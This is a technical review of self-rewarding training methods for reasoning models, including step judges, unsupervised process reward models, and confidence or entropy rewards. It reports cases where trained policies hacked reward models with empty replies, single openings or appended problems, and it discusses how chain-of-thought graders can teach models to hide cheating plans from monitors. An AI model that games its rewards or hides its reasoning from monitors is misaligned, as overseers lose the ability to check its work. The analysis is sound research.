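These averages give every test equal weight, but two of the tests are very small. AMC2023, from an American school competition, appears to have 40 problems, because its scores move in steps of 2.5 points. Scores on AIME2024, from a harder competition, move in steps of about 3.3 points, which implies 30 problems. The smaller model's ten-point gain on AMC2023 therefore amounts to four more problems solved. The larger model solved five more problems on AMC2023 and three more on AIME2024, and those eight problems account for about 80 percent of its average gain. The larger baseline's drop in the last round also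 came mostly from these two tests, since it lost four problems on AMC2023 and two on AIME2024 and barely changed elsewhere.

The gains are smaller when averaged over only the four larger tests. The smaller model gains 2.6 points with step comparisons and 0.9 with whole-response scores, and the 72B model gains 1.3 and 0.2. Step comparisons still do better at both sizes, but for the 72B model the difference is hard to distinguish from noise. On Gaokao2023En, a set of Chinese university entrance questions in English, the paper reports two scores for the same 72B $M_1$ without search, 67.3 in one table and 66.2 in another. This 1.1-point difference is as large as the model's gain on three of the four larger tests. The clearest improvement is the smaller model's on MATH, from 69.5 to 73.3 percent, while the baseline rose from 69.0 to 70.2.

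Even a solid advantage over the baseline would not show that judging single steps caused it, because the methods also differed in other ways. The baseline used scores instead of comparisons, a prompt that wasn't written for mathematics, and different examples to teach the judge. A baseline that compared two whole solutions would have isolated the effect of judging single steps.

### How much of this is self-improvement?

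Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains from $M_1$ to $M_4$ solely to self-rewarding. That is accurate for those three rounds, but most of the judge's ability came from outside the model.

To build the judging examples, the team trained a separate process reward model on PRM800K, the 800,000 human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. The team then ran a tree search over solutions and, at each branching point, took the steps that this reward model rated best and worst. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared the two steps and explained its choice. The team kept a pair only if o1 agreed with the reward model and gave the same verdict with the two steps in either order. This left 4,679 comparisons, and the team used 500 of them as a test set. o1 also split nearly 29,000 existing solutions into numbered steps to teach the model this format.

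With three examples in its prompt, the 7B base model judged 57.2 percent of the test pairs correctly, not far above chance. After fine-tuning, it judged 92.8 percent correctly. Fine-tuning also raised its average accuracy at solving problems from 36.1 to 51.3 percent, over three times the gain from the three self-rewarding rounds combined. For the 72B model, fine-tuning added 7.3 points and self-rewarding 4.7.

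After that, the judge stayed about as good as it was.

| Judge accuracy on 500 fixed pairs, percent | $M_0$ | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ | $M_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 57.2 | 92.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| 72B | 73.4 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.6 |

On 500 pairs, the 7B model's lowest and final scores differ by only three verdicts. That is too small a difference to support Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that the judge first declines slightly as it trains on mathematics and then improves along with the model's mathematical ability. Beyond the initial fine-tuning, these figures don't support the paper's claim that judging ability trends upward. They do show that three rounds of training on solutions didn't noticeably damage the judge.

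Other self-trained judges have been less steady. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model also evaluates its own judgements. One measure of the judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 57.7 to 66.6 percent in the second round, then fell to 63.0 percent by the fourth.

The 92 percent figure probably overstates the judge's accuracy during training. The test pairs include only those on which a reward model and o1 agreed, which excludes doubtful cases, and each pair contrasts the best and worst steps from a search. During training, the judge compares six samples from a single policy, which may differ only slightly. The test set also stays fixed while the policy changes. If $M_3$ stops making obvious errors but still makes subtle ones, its judge has harder comparisons to make than $M_1$'s did, and accuracy on the old pairs would not show a decline. Human labels for a sample of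 each model's own candidate pairs would give a direct measure of the judge's accuracy during training.

A separate test gives better evidence that the model's verdicts can pick out better steps than the ones it writes by default. The 72B model wrote six candidates for each step and used its own verdicts to choose one, with no further training. On MATH, this raised $M_1$'s accuracy to 79.1 percent, from 76.0 percent when it took its most probable text, and raised $M_4$'s from 76.6 to 79.3 percent. Selection therefore added about three points before the self-rewarding rounds and nearly as much after them. The training itself added only 0.6 points, so the policy had learned little of what the verdicts could teach it. On GSM8K, the benefit of selection shrank from 1.9 to 0.8 points, which is closer to what Song and colleagues found when they trained models repeatedly on their own filtered answers.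 On Gaokao2023En, selection lowered $M_1$'s accuracy by 1.3 points.

It is unclear whether updating the judge together with the policy matters. Since the judge's measured accuracy hardly changed, a frozen copy of $M_1$ might have judged all three rounds just as well, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this. If a frozen copy did work as well, the method would amount to training a judge on outside labels once and then training a policy against it. That would still be useful, because outside labels would be needed only at the start, unlike in methods that keep supplying them to the judge.

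*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, but these don't settle the matter either, because the reward it analyses is the log-probability of a response under the model's current policy. That reward is higher for the faulty discount step whenever the policy is more likely to write it than the correct one. A written verdict can still favour the correct step in that case, and the approach of Zhang and colleagues depends on it doing so.

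### Fewer and longer steps

Training also reduced the average number of steps per solution on MATH, from 8.41 to 5.54 for the 72B model and from 9.35 to 5.21 for the 7B model. The 72B model's steps became 58 percent longer. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to write longer, better steps that reach the answer sooner, though they add that the judge's preferences also contributed.

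Multiplying the 72B model's average number of steps by their average length suggests that it wrote only about 4 percent more in total. The model was mostly fitting the same amount of working into fewer steps, and the comparison method could produce this without any improvement in reasoning. All six candidates start from the same point, so one that does more work gets further. On the shirt problem, a candidate that takes off the discount and adds the tax in one step, ending at 32.40, looks more impressive than one that stops at 30. If the judge prefers the longer step, the rejected one may be entirely correct and have lost only because it stopped earlier.

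The judge may be right to prefer longer steps, since fewer transitions leave fewer places for the reasoning to go wrong. But accuracy on the larger tests rose too little to show that the new format improves reasoning rather than just matching the judge's preference. Comparing the judge's verdicts on equally correct steps of different lengths would show how strongly it favours length.

Longer steps also weaken the case for step rewards. These rewards are meant to identify which part of a solution deserves credit, and they are less precise when each step contains several operations. In the extreme case, the whole solution is one step, and comparing steps is the same as comparing whole responses. Nothing in the loss prevents steps from growing longer, because the policy's own output determines where they end.

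### Pressure on the written reasoning

A judge that reads reasoning can reward a step for being correct only if the correctness shows in the text, and a confident tone, a familiar layout or a plausible explanation can also influence its verdict. Repeated training reinforces whatever the judge favors, so the steps may become clearer to readers, or they may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured the number and length of steps but did not test whether people could follow them or find errors in them more easily. A step that combines the discount and the tax is harder to check than two separate steps, even when it is correct.

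This matters most when people use a model's reasoning to supervise it. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, reasoning that comes before the answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. If a grader also reads the chain of thought and lowers the reward when it finds such a plan, the model can raise its reward either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the plan down. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, and the monitor misses the cheating when the plan isn't written down.

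OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. OpenAI presents the guidelines as its current best practices and expects to revise them.

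Step-level self-rewarding conflicts with that advice if the steps are the chain of thought, because a judge has to read every step. Using human annotators as judges instead of the model would not remove the conflict, since the reward would still depend on how the reasoning reads. A possible compromise is to let the model think in a chain of thought that no grader sees, and have the judge compare steps only in the solution the model writes afterwards. The reward would then apply to an explanation meant for readers, but a judge that never sees the chain of thought can't tell whether the explanation is faithful to it.

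## Reading step judgements from a model's next-token probabilities

Comparing steps in writing takes a lot of generated text, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues first had to train their judge on outside labels. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems. They have a language model rate each step with a plus or minus sign, then train a process reward model (PRM), called uPRM, on the probability of each sign. This training uses no step labels or known answers.

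### Scoring each possible first error

The method looks only for the first wrong step. A solution with $T$ steps has $T+1$ possible verdicts, because it may contain no error. To rate the verdict that step $j$ is the first error, the method puts a plus after every earlier step, puts a minus after step $j$, and drops the rest. For the verdict "no error", every step gets a plus. The model reads the marked text, and the method looks up the probability of each sign where it stands, rescaled so that plus and minus add up to 1. The score is the sum of the logarithms:

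$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

For "no error", the first term disappears and the sum covers all the steps.

The faulty shirt solution can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. After the discount step, which ends at 15 dollars, the model gives the minus sign a probability of 0.7. If that step has a plus instead, the model gives the minus sign a probability of 0.2 after the tax step.

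| Verdict | Signs | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount step is the first error | − | log 0.7 = −0.36 | 0.70 |
| The tax step is the first error | + − | log 0.3 + log 0.2 = −2.81 | 0.06 |
| No error | + + | log 0.3 + log 0.8 = −1.43 | 0.24 |

The verdicts' probabilities add up to 1, so each score is the logarithm of the model's probability for that verdict. A model that makes the same misreading might give the minus signs probabilities of only 0.2 and 0.1. "No error" would then be the most probable verdict, at 0.72.

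When the model is unsure about the steps of a long solution, picking the highest score can mark the first step as wrong even though the model favours plus at every step. Suppose a solution has ten correct steps, and the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.7 after each. "No error" then has a probability of only $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03, while "the first step is wrong" has 0.3.

### Scoring several solutions together

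uPRM's training signal comes from scoring a batch of solutions as one long text. Each solution follows the earlier ones and their signs, and the joint score is the average

$$S(j_1,\dots,j_N)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}S(j_n\mid\text{earlier solutions with their signs}).$$

Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, had already used joint inference to answer many unlabelled questions of the same kind. The earlier verdicts work like examples in a prompt. If they are right, they should make the right verdicts on the next solution more probable, so a set of correct verdicts tends to score well. But the score measures how consistent the verdicts are with each other, so verdicts that repeat the same mistake can also score well.

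Gadetsky and colleagues ran into an extreme form of this. The joint score could become very high when every solution had the same label, whatever the steps contained, because another plus is easy to predict after a dozen solutions with only plus signs. They found two such degenerate answers: calling every solution correct and calling every first step wrong.

Their correction subtracts a penalty when these two verdicts become too common. Each solution has a weight $W_n=1+\tfrac12\log(T_n+1)$. If $C$ is the total weight of the solutions with either verdict, the penalty is

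$$\frac1N\max\Big(0,\;C-0.75\sum_n W_n\Big).$$

The penalty applies only when the two verdicts cover more than 75 percent of the batch by weight. If all the solutions had two steps and were labelled "no error", the penalty would be 0.39. Changing the 75 percent threshold made no significant difference in the experiments. The penalty relies on each batch containing enough incorrect solutions, since it would also apply to a batch in which nearly every solution is correct.

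### Training the process reward model

uPRM starts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same model that supplies the scores. Training adds a small set of adjustable weights, and a small network that turns the model's internal state after each step into a probability that the step is correct. These probabilities define a distribution $p_\theta$ over the possible verdicts on a solution.

The training text is the solutions in PRM800K, without their human labels. The method packs 80 steps into a batch, or about 13 solutions. uPRM samples a verdict for each solution, the scoring model rates the whole set, and the update makes high-scoring verdicts more probable. The objective is

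$$\mathbb E\big[S(j_1,\dots,j_N)\big]+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_n H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau_n)\big),$$

where $\tau_n$ is a solution and $H$ is the entropy of uPRM's verdict on it. The entropy term keeps uPRM from settling on one verdict too early. With $\gamma=1$, entropy fell almost to zero within 400 updates, and the joint score rose highest, a sign that uPRM might be exploiting quirks of the score. With $\gamma=9$, the verdicts stayed nearly uniform. Gadetsky and colleagues used 3. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 for a supervised PRM on the same data. Once trained, uPRM reads one solution at a time.

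### Finding errors on ProcessBench

The most direct test is whether uPRM can find the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, built from 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems from four mathematics datasets. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each solution or judged the solution correct. The team discarded about 30 percent of the solutions because fewer than three annotators agreed.

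The annotations also show that checking only the final answer can reward faulty work. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5 percent contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. The last two are sets of olympiad-level problems.

The benchmark's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones. For a faulty solution, the judge must name the exact step that contains the error. A judge that calls every solution correct scores zero.

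| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, signs only, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM, from the same model | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, written critiques, vote of eight | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B PRM, trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The first two rows come from Gadetsky and colleagues, and the other two from Zheng and colleagues. uPRM scores 8 to 13 F1 points higher than the same model used as a judge. The gain of "up to 15 points" that Gadetsky and colleagues highlight refers only to accuracy on the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, which rose from 19 to 34 percent.

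### Where the gain comes from

Since the method adds no labels, the improvement has to come from something the 14B model could already do. If the method scored each solution separately, the distribution that maximises the objective would be proportional to $q(j)^{1/\gamma}$, where $q(j)$ is the judge's probability for verdict $j$. With $\gamma=3$, the shirt probabilities of 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06 would become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.21. The verdicts would be less certain but in the same order, so a perfectly trained uPRM would choose the same verdicts as the judge and score no better.

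Joint scoring breaks this equivalence, because the best verdict on one solution then depends on the others. Joint scoring is the most likely source of the gain, and Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the gain to it. However, they compare a trained PRM with an untrained judge, and training could help by itself if fitting one small set of weights to thousands of solutions evens out erratic verdicts. Testing a PRM trained on separate scores would show how much joint scoring and training each contribute.

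It is also unclear what uPRM learns from the other solutions. The batches are in random order, so neighbouring solutions usually concern different problems, and the model can't find errors just by comparing their answers. The solutions can still share a standard for when a step should get a minus. The original judge was too strict, finding an error in 56 percent of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. A more lenient judge would do better on correct solutions, and also on faulty ones where the original had marked a step before the real error. Some of the gain may therefore come from better calibration rather than better mathematical reasoning.

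The same model judges steps better when it writes critiques first. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct beats uPRM on all four datasets when it can reason before its verdict, although it needs eight critiques per solution. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 63.8 on ProcessBench with written reasoning and 47.5 when it gave only labels. So the judge that uPRM improves on, which gives no written reasoning, is weaker than the same model writing critiques.

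Small models now do far better with outside labels. Fan and colleagues reward a model's critique only when its verdict on the final answer is right. A 4B reasoning model trained on 3,200 solutions labelled this way averaged 85.2, compared with 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct without such training. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a process reward model trained on pseudo-labels, and the best overall result for one trained with large-scale step supervision.

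### Choosing among finished solutions

A PRM can be useful, for example for picking the best of several solutions, even if it doesn't locate errors precisely. Gadetsky and colleagues used uPRM's score for the last step as the score for the whole solution.

With up to 256 samples per problem, uPRM beat a majority vote by as much as 6.9 points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a tree search in which uPRM also chose which partial solutions to continue. The model's average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 14.6 percent with one sample to 31.7 percent. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same search beat the vote by 4.4 points. Larger models benefited less, because their majority vote was already strong, and the tree search made their results worse.

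uPRM also matched supervised PRMs at choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table sets these results beside the models' average scores on ProcessBench.

| PRM | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best of eight, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 60.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 60.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 60.8 |
| uPRM | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4 |

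A perfect selector would have reached 69.1 percent. The PRMs' selection scores differ by less than a point, even though the best at finding errors scores twice as high on ProcessBench as the worst. Matching them in selection is therefore weak evidence that uPRM judges steps as well as a supervised PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that a PRM doesn't need to find errors precisely to be useful.

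### Using uPRM as a training reward

The reinforcement learning test used PURE, a training method that bases a solution's reward on roughly its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. Gadetsky and colleagues compared uPRM with an answer check and with a supervised PRM that had the same architecture and training solutions but learned from the human labels. The figures are average accuracies on MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

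| Policy | Answer check | Supervised PRM | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed | 48.6* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |

An asterisk marks results from the last checkpoint before reward hacking in at least one run. Both Math models completed training with uPRM and showed no sign of hacking. With the supervised PRM, all three policies eventually hacked the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B within 50 updates. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the data did not reliably prevent or delay the hacking.

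Qwen2.5-7B hacked both PRMs, in different ways. With the supervised PRM, the model collapsed after about 30 updates and began to produce empty or almost empty responses, which still earned rewards of around 0.65. With uPRM, after about 100 updates, the model began to write one sensible opening step and then stop. On the shirt problem, the equivalent would be "We start with the $40 price and the 25 percent discount." Openings like this earned rewards of 0.94 to 0.99.

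uPRM correctly approves a step that contains no error, but a correct step doesn't have to make progress. Because PURE bases the reward on the weakest step, each further step can lower the reward but hardly raise it, so the model can safely stop early. Adding up step scores instead rewards unnecessary steps.

To find out why uPRM resisted the empty responses, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM by ordinary supervised learning on labels that uPRM produced. Qwen2.5-7B hacked this PRM too, but by writing a full solution as a single long step. The empty responses did not return, which suggests that the labels, rather than the way uPRM learned, determine the kind of hacking. They tested this with only one policy and leave the exact cause open. The single long step is the extreme case of the longer steps that Zhang, Liu and colleagues saw.

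A 14B model supplied the scores and became the PRM, while the policies had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so these runs are not strictly self-judgement. The smallest policy gained four points more from uPRM than from checked answers, but it may have been learning from a more capable model. uPRM does judge itself in one sense, since it learns from the judgements of the model it started as. It is unclear whether Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could supply its own scores, because joint scoring requires a model that can read long batches and already judges steps reasonably well.

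### Tracing a frozen judge's verdict to tokens

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the policy from before training as the judge, so the two are the same size. The judge reads a complete response $o$ to a request $x$ and decides whether the response meets a criterion $c$, such as advising a patient to see a doctor. The model produces the verdict itself, but the criteria come with the datasets.

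If the verdict $z$ is "true", the method traces it back to the response's tokens. Inside the judge, each token is a vector $e_t$, its embedding. The method calculates how the log-probability of the verdict would change with each vector, and turns the results into shares of the reward:

$$b_t=e_t^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t}\log p_{\text{judge}}(z\mid x,o,c),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(b_t/\kappa)}{\sum_k\exp(b_k/\kappa)},\qquad r_t=\alpha_t\,r(x,o).$$

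Here $r(x,o)$ is the reward for meeting the criterion, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the reward concentrates on a few tokens. To a first approximation, $b_t$ is how much the log-probability of the verdict would fall if the token's vector were set to zero. Each token's return is its own share of the reward plus the shares of all later tokens, and GRPO normalises the returns over all tokens in the group.

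Suppose the criterion requires a response to give the price as $32.40, and treat a short response as three tokens: an opening, the price and a closing remark. With invented $b$ values of 0, 2 and 0 and $\kappa=1$, their shares are 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and their returns are 1.00, 0.89 and 0.11. If the only other response in the group fails the criterion, the three advantages are +1.53, +1.28 and −0.52. The opening gets more credit than the price, and the harmless closing remark becomes less probable. Tracing the verdict varies the credit between tokens, but a token's credit also depends on its position.

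The method also gives little information about which step contains an error. A response that fails a criterion gets no reward for that criterion, whichever step caused the failure. If the response ended at 16.20, the faulty discount step and the tax step, which added no error, would both have a return of zero.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the method on two medical datasets and two datasets of scientific or academic questions, and used a larger model as the final grader. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. RuscaRL is a competing method that also uses the criteria to guide the policy's exploration.

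| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| GRPO, one reward per response | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| *Grad2Reward*, frozen copy as judge | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| *Grad2Reward*, Qwen3-30B as judge | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 |

Across three policies and four datasets, *Grad2Reward* beat RuscaRL in ten of twelve comparisons. It also matched ordinary GRPO's scores in little more than half the training steps. Replacing the 1.5B judge with a 30B one added at most 1.4 points, perhaps because checking a response against a specific written criterion is fairly easy.

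The evidence for the particular formula is less clear. An ablation replaces $b_t$ with the size of the gradient alone. In its table, the row labelled GRPO repeats the untrained model's scores, so the large gains shown for every variant are gains over the untrained model. Compared with the real GRPO scores, the size-only variants do worse on HealthBench and RaR-Science and better on the other two datasets, while the full formula does better on all four. The paper's mathematics experiment does not test self-judgement, because it uses a separate outcome reward model as the judge.

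### What freezing the judge changes

A frozen judge always gives the same approval probabilities for the same text, so training can't raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, which can happen when the judge and policy share weights. Zhang, Lu and colleagues give this as their reason for freezing the judge, but they did not compare it with one that changes during training.

Freezing also preserves the judge's mistakes throughout training, even if the policy could have learned from other problems to avoid them. The policy's text still changes, and the judge can be unreliable on the new text. uPRM was fixed while Qwen2.5-7B trained against it, and the policy still learned to produce the one-step response. An updated judge might learn to reject such responses, or its judgements might drift along with the policy. The step comparisons of Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't show which is more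 likely.

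## Confidence and entropy as rewards

A confidence reward is calculated from the probabilities that the policy computed as it wrote, so it needs no judge. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses this idea in a method called Intuitor, which leaves GRPO unchanged but replaces the check of the final answer with a score called *self-certainty*.

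### Two measures of confidence

At each position $t$ of a response $y$, the policy has a distribution $p_t$ over its vocabulary $V$. Self-certainty measures how far that distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, and averages the result over the response:

$$\text{SC}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big).$$

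An entropy reward is the negative of the average entropy, $-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H_t$. The two scores often, but not always, agree. Suppose the policy has just written "25" in the shirt problem, and its vocabulary has only four tokens: "percent", "dollars" and two irrelevant words.

| Distribution | Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
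| Peaked | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| Split between two | 0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.70 | 3.57 |

Both measures rate the peaked distribution as more confident than the flat one. They differ on the last row, where the policy splits its probability between "percent" and "dollars". Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty weights every token equally, so it rises steeply as unlikely tokens become even less likely. It is highest in the last row because the policy gives almost no probability to the two irrelevant words. Real vocabularies have many thousands of tokens, and the ones that are irrelevant at a given position, which are nearly all of them, dominate the self-certainty average.

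Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses than entropy, and better at picking good answers. In their own comparison, an entropy reward soon reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B to repeating a single character. (The formula they print for that reward has the wrong sign, but the repetition suggests that the code rewarded low entropy, as intended.)

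### One score for the whole response

Self-certainty is a whole-response reward, because it averages contributions from all the tokens and GRPO then gives every token the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe it as "process-aware" because every token contributes to it.

As an example with invented scores, a faulty shirt solution of 40 tokens has a self-certainty of 4 at the word "dollars" and 20 at every other token, so it averages 19.6. A correct solution of the same length has four tokens that score 4, perhaps because it explains the percentage more carefully, and averages 18.4. If a group contains two copies of each, the faulty solutions get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1. An answer check would reverse the signs. With self-certainty as the reward, training makes every token of the faulty solution more probable, including "dollars", where self-certainty was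 low.

The example also shows how GRPO magnifies small differences. The averages differ by only 1.2, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages as large as those a correctness reward would give right and wrong answers. Confidence scores almost never tie, so even when all four solutions in a group are correct, a confidence reward gives at least one a negative advantage.

### Intuitor against checked answers

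The main experiments trained base models from the Qwen2.5 family on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each update used 128 problems with seven solutions each, and a run lasted 58 updates, about one pass through the data. The comparison runs used GRPO with the true answers and the same settings. For the 7B and 14B models, Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more solutions, because training collapsed with the original setup.

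The table shows accuracy in percent. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and CRUXEval-O asks for the output of a short Python function.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B, true answers | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 |
| 1.5B, self-certainty | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| 3B, untrained | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
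| 3B, true answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| 3B, self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| 7B, untrained | 55.3 | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| 7B, true answers | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| 7B, self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| 14B, untrained | 75.1 | 67.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 |
| 14B, true answers | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| 14B, self-certainty | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

Self-certainty rewards a model without checking its output against a correct answer. In mathematics, the small models trained with it came within about four points of those trained with the true answers, and the larger models matched or beat them.

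Zhao and colleagues put more emphasis on code. After training on mathematics alone, the 3B model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 9.3 to 15.3 with self-certainty as the reward, and fell slightly with true answers. They attribute this to the longer reasoning that Intuitor encourages, since its models often explain a plan before they write the program. But the advantage on LiveCodeBench disappears at 7B and 14B. At 3B, it depends on the penalty for drifting from the original model. The score was 9.0 with a much smaller penalty and 8.1 with none, no better than before training. When the team trained the 3B model on programming problems instead, it scored the same 15.3, which suggests that the model was learning a general way of answering rather than anything about code.

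The untrained scores support that reading. The 7B model starts 12 points below the 3B model on GSM8K, although it is more capable. Qwen3-14B, which the team also trained, starts at 48.0 percent on GSM8K but 79.4 percent on the much harder MATH500. Scores like these must reflect trouble with the prompt or the answer format, as well as ability. In one programming example, the 3B model copied the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE" from the prompt for the first 20 updates.

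Learning with self-certainty was also very fast. After ten updates, the 3B model had reached 81.1 percent on GSM8K and 61.8 percent on MATH500, slightly above its final scores. With true answers it had reached 75.8 and 59.6 percent and was still improving. The two rewards worked best in sequence. A pass with self-certainty followed by a pass with true answers gave 67.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 64.4 percent for two passes with true answers. Averaging the two advantages did not help.

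### Frozen and updated confidence

In Intuitor, the policy being trained also supplies the self-certainty scores, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with using scores from a frozen copy of the base model. At around update 100, the policy trained against the frozen copy learned to answer the question and then add a second problem with its solution. An easy problem with a familiar solution adds many tokens that the base model predicts with high confidence, which raises the average self-certainty score. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The run with an updated scorer stayed stable, and they conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation.

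This is the opposite of the case for freezing the judge in *Grad2Reward*. But that judge applies a written criterion, and adding an irrelevant problem doesn't help a response meet it. A frozen confidence score has no criterion, so any predictable text earns reward.

However, this conclusion is too strong. When the team first tried the original recipe on larger models, with an updated scorer, the 7B model also solved the given problem and then went straight on to an unrelated one, and it did so more often as training continued. The model already did this before training, so the updated reward did not cause the behavior, but it did not suppress it either. The team fixed the problem with a simpler prompt and gentler settings.

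How the score enters the update also matters. Intuitor uses self-certainty only to weight the policy's sampled responses. When Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted the model's parameters to raise self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

### Entropy rewards

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the average entropy reward in a method called RENT. They trained six chat-tuned models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, and accuracy rose on nearly every test. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 76.2 to 82.3 percent on MATH500. Except on GSM8K, which has a separate training set, they deliberately trained each model on the test problems, without the answers, because they wanted a method that adapts a model to the questions it faces.

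He and colleagues describe two versions of EM-RL (Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). One uses the same token-level entropy as RENT. The other uses the average log-probability of the tokens the policy sampled, the reward that did worse than self-verification on Countdown. The versions differ when the policy samples an unlikely token, because only the second penalises that choice itself. With the peaked distribution in the table above, the entropy is 0.17 whichever token the policy samples, while the log-probability is −0.03 for the most likely token and −4.61 for any of the others.

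In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove under simplifying assumptions that self-certainty and both entropy rewards reduce the policy's entropy. Their proof for self-certainty covers the direct adjustment that Zhao and colleagues found to collapse, so it describes Intuitor's update only loosely. In long runs, the rewards fail in different ways, some through repetition and others through very short or very long responses.

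### Where in a response the doubt falls

Averaging confidence across a response discards where it was low, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found that position matters. Confidence in the last part of a response predicted whether the answer was right much better than confidence in the first part. Confidence in the tokens of the final answer itself was a poor predictor, even though the paper's introduction calls those tokens the most useful.

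The shirt problem suggests why. Once the policy has written "15 × 1.08 =", the tokens "16.20" follow almost automatically, whether or not 15 is the right sale price. The text just before the answer may still show some doubt about the method. RENT's reward nevertheless averages over the whole response.

A method from 2026 uses position directly. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, noticed that uncertain tokens come in clusters. They define a *high-entropy phase* that begins at a token whose entropy is in the top 1 percent and ends after two consecutive low-entropy tokens. If phase $n$ has $m_n$ tokens and its midpoint is at position $p_n$ in a response of length $L$, the *entropy centroid* is

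$$C=\frac{\sum_n m_n p_n}{L\sum_n m_n}.$$

It works like a centre of mass. A low value means most of the uncertainty came early, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues interpret as exploring first and then settling on a method. A high value means the model was still unsure near the end.

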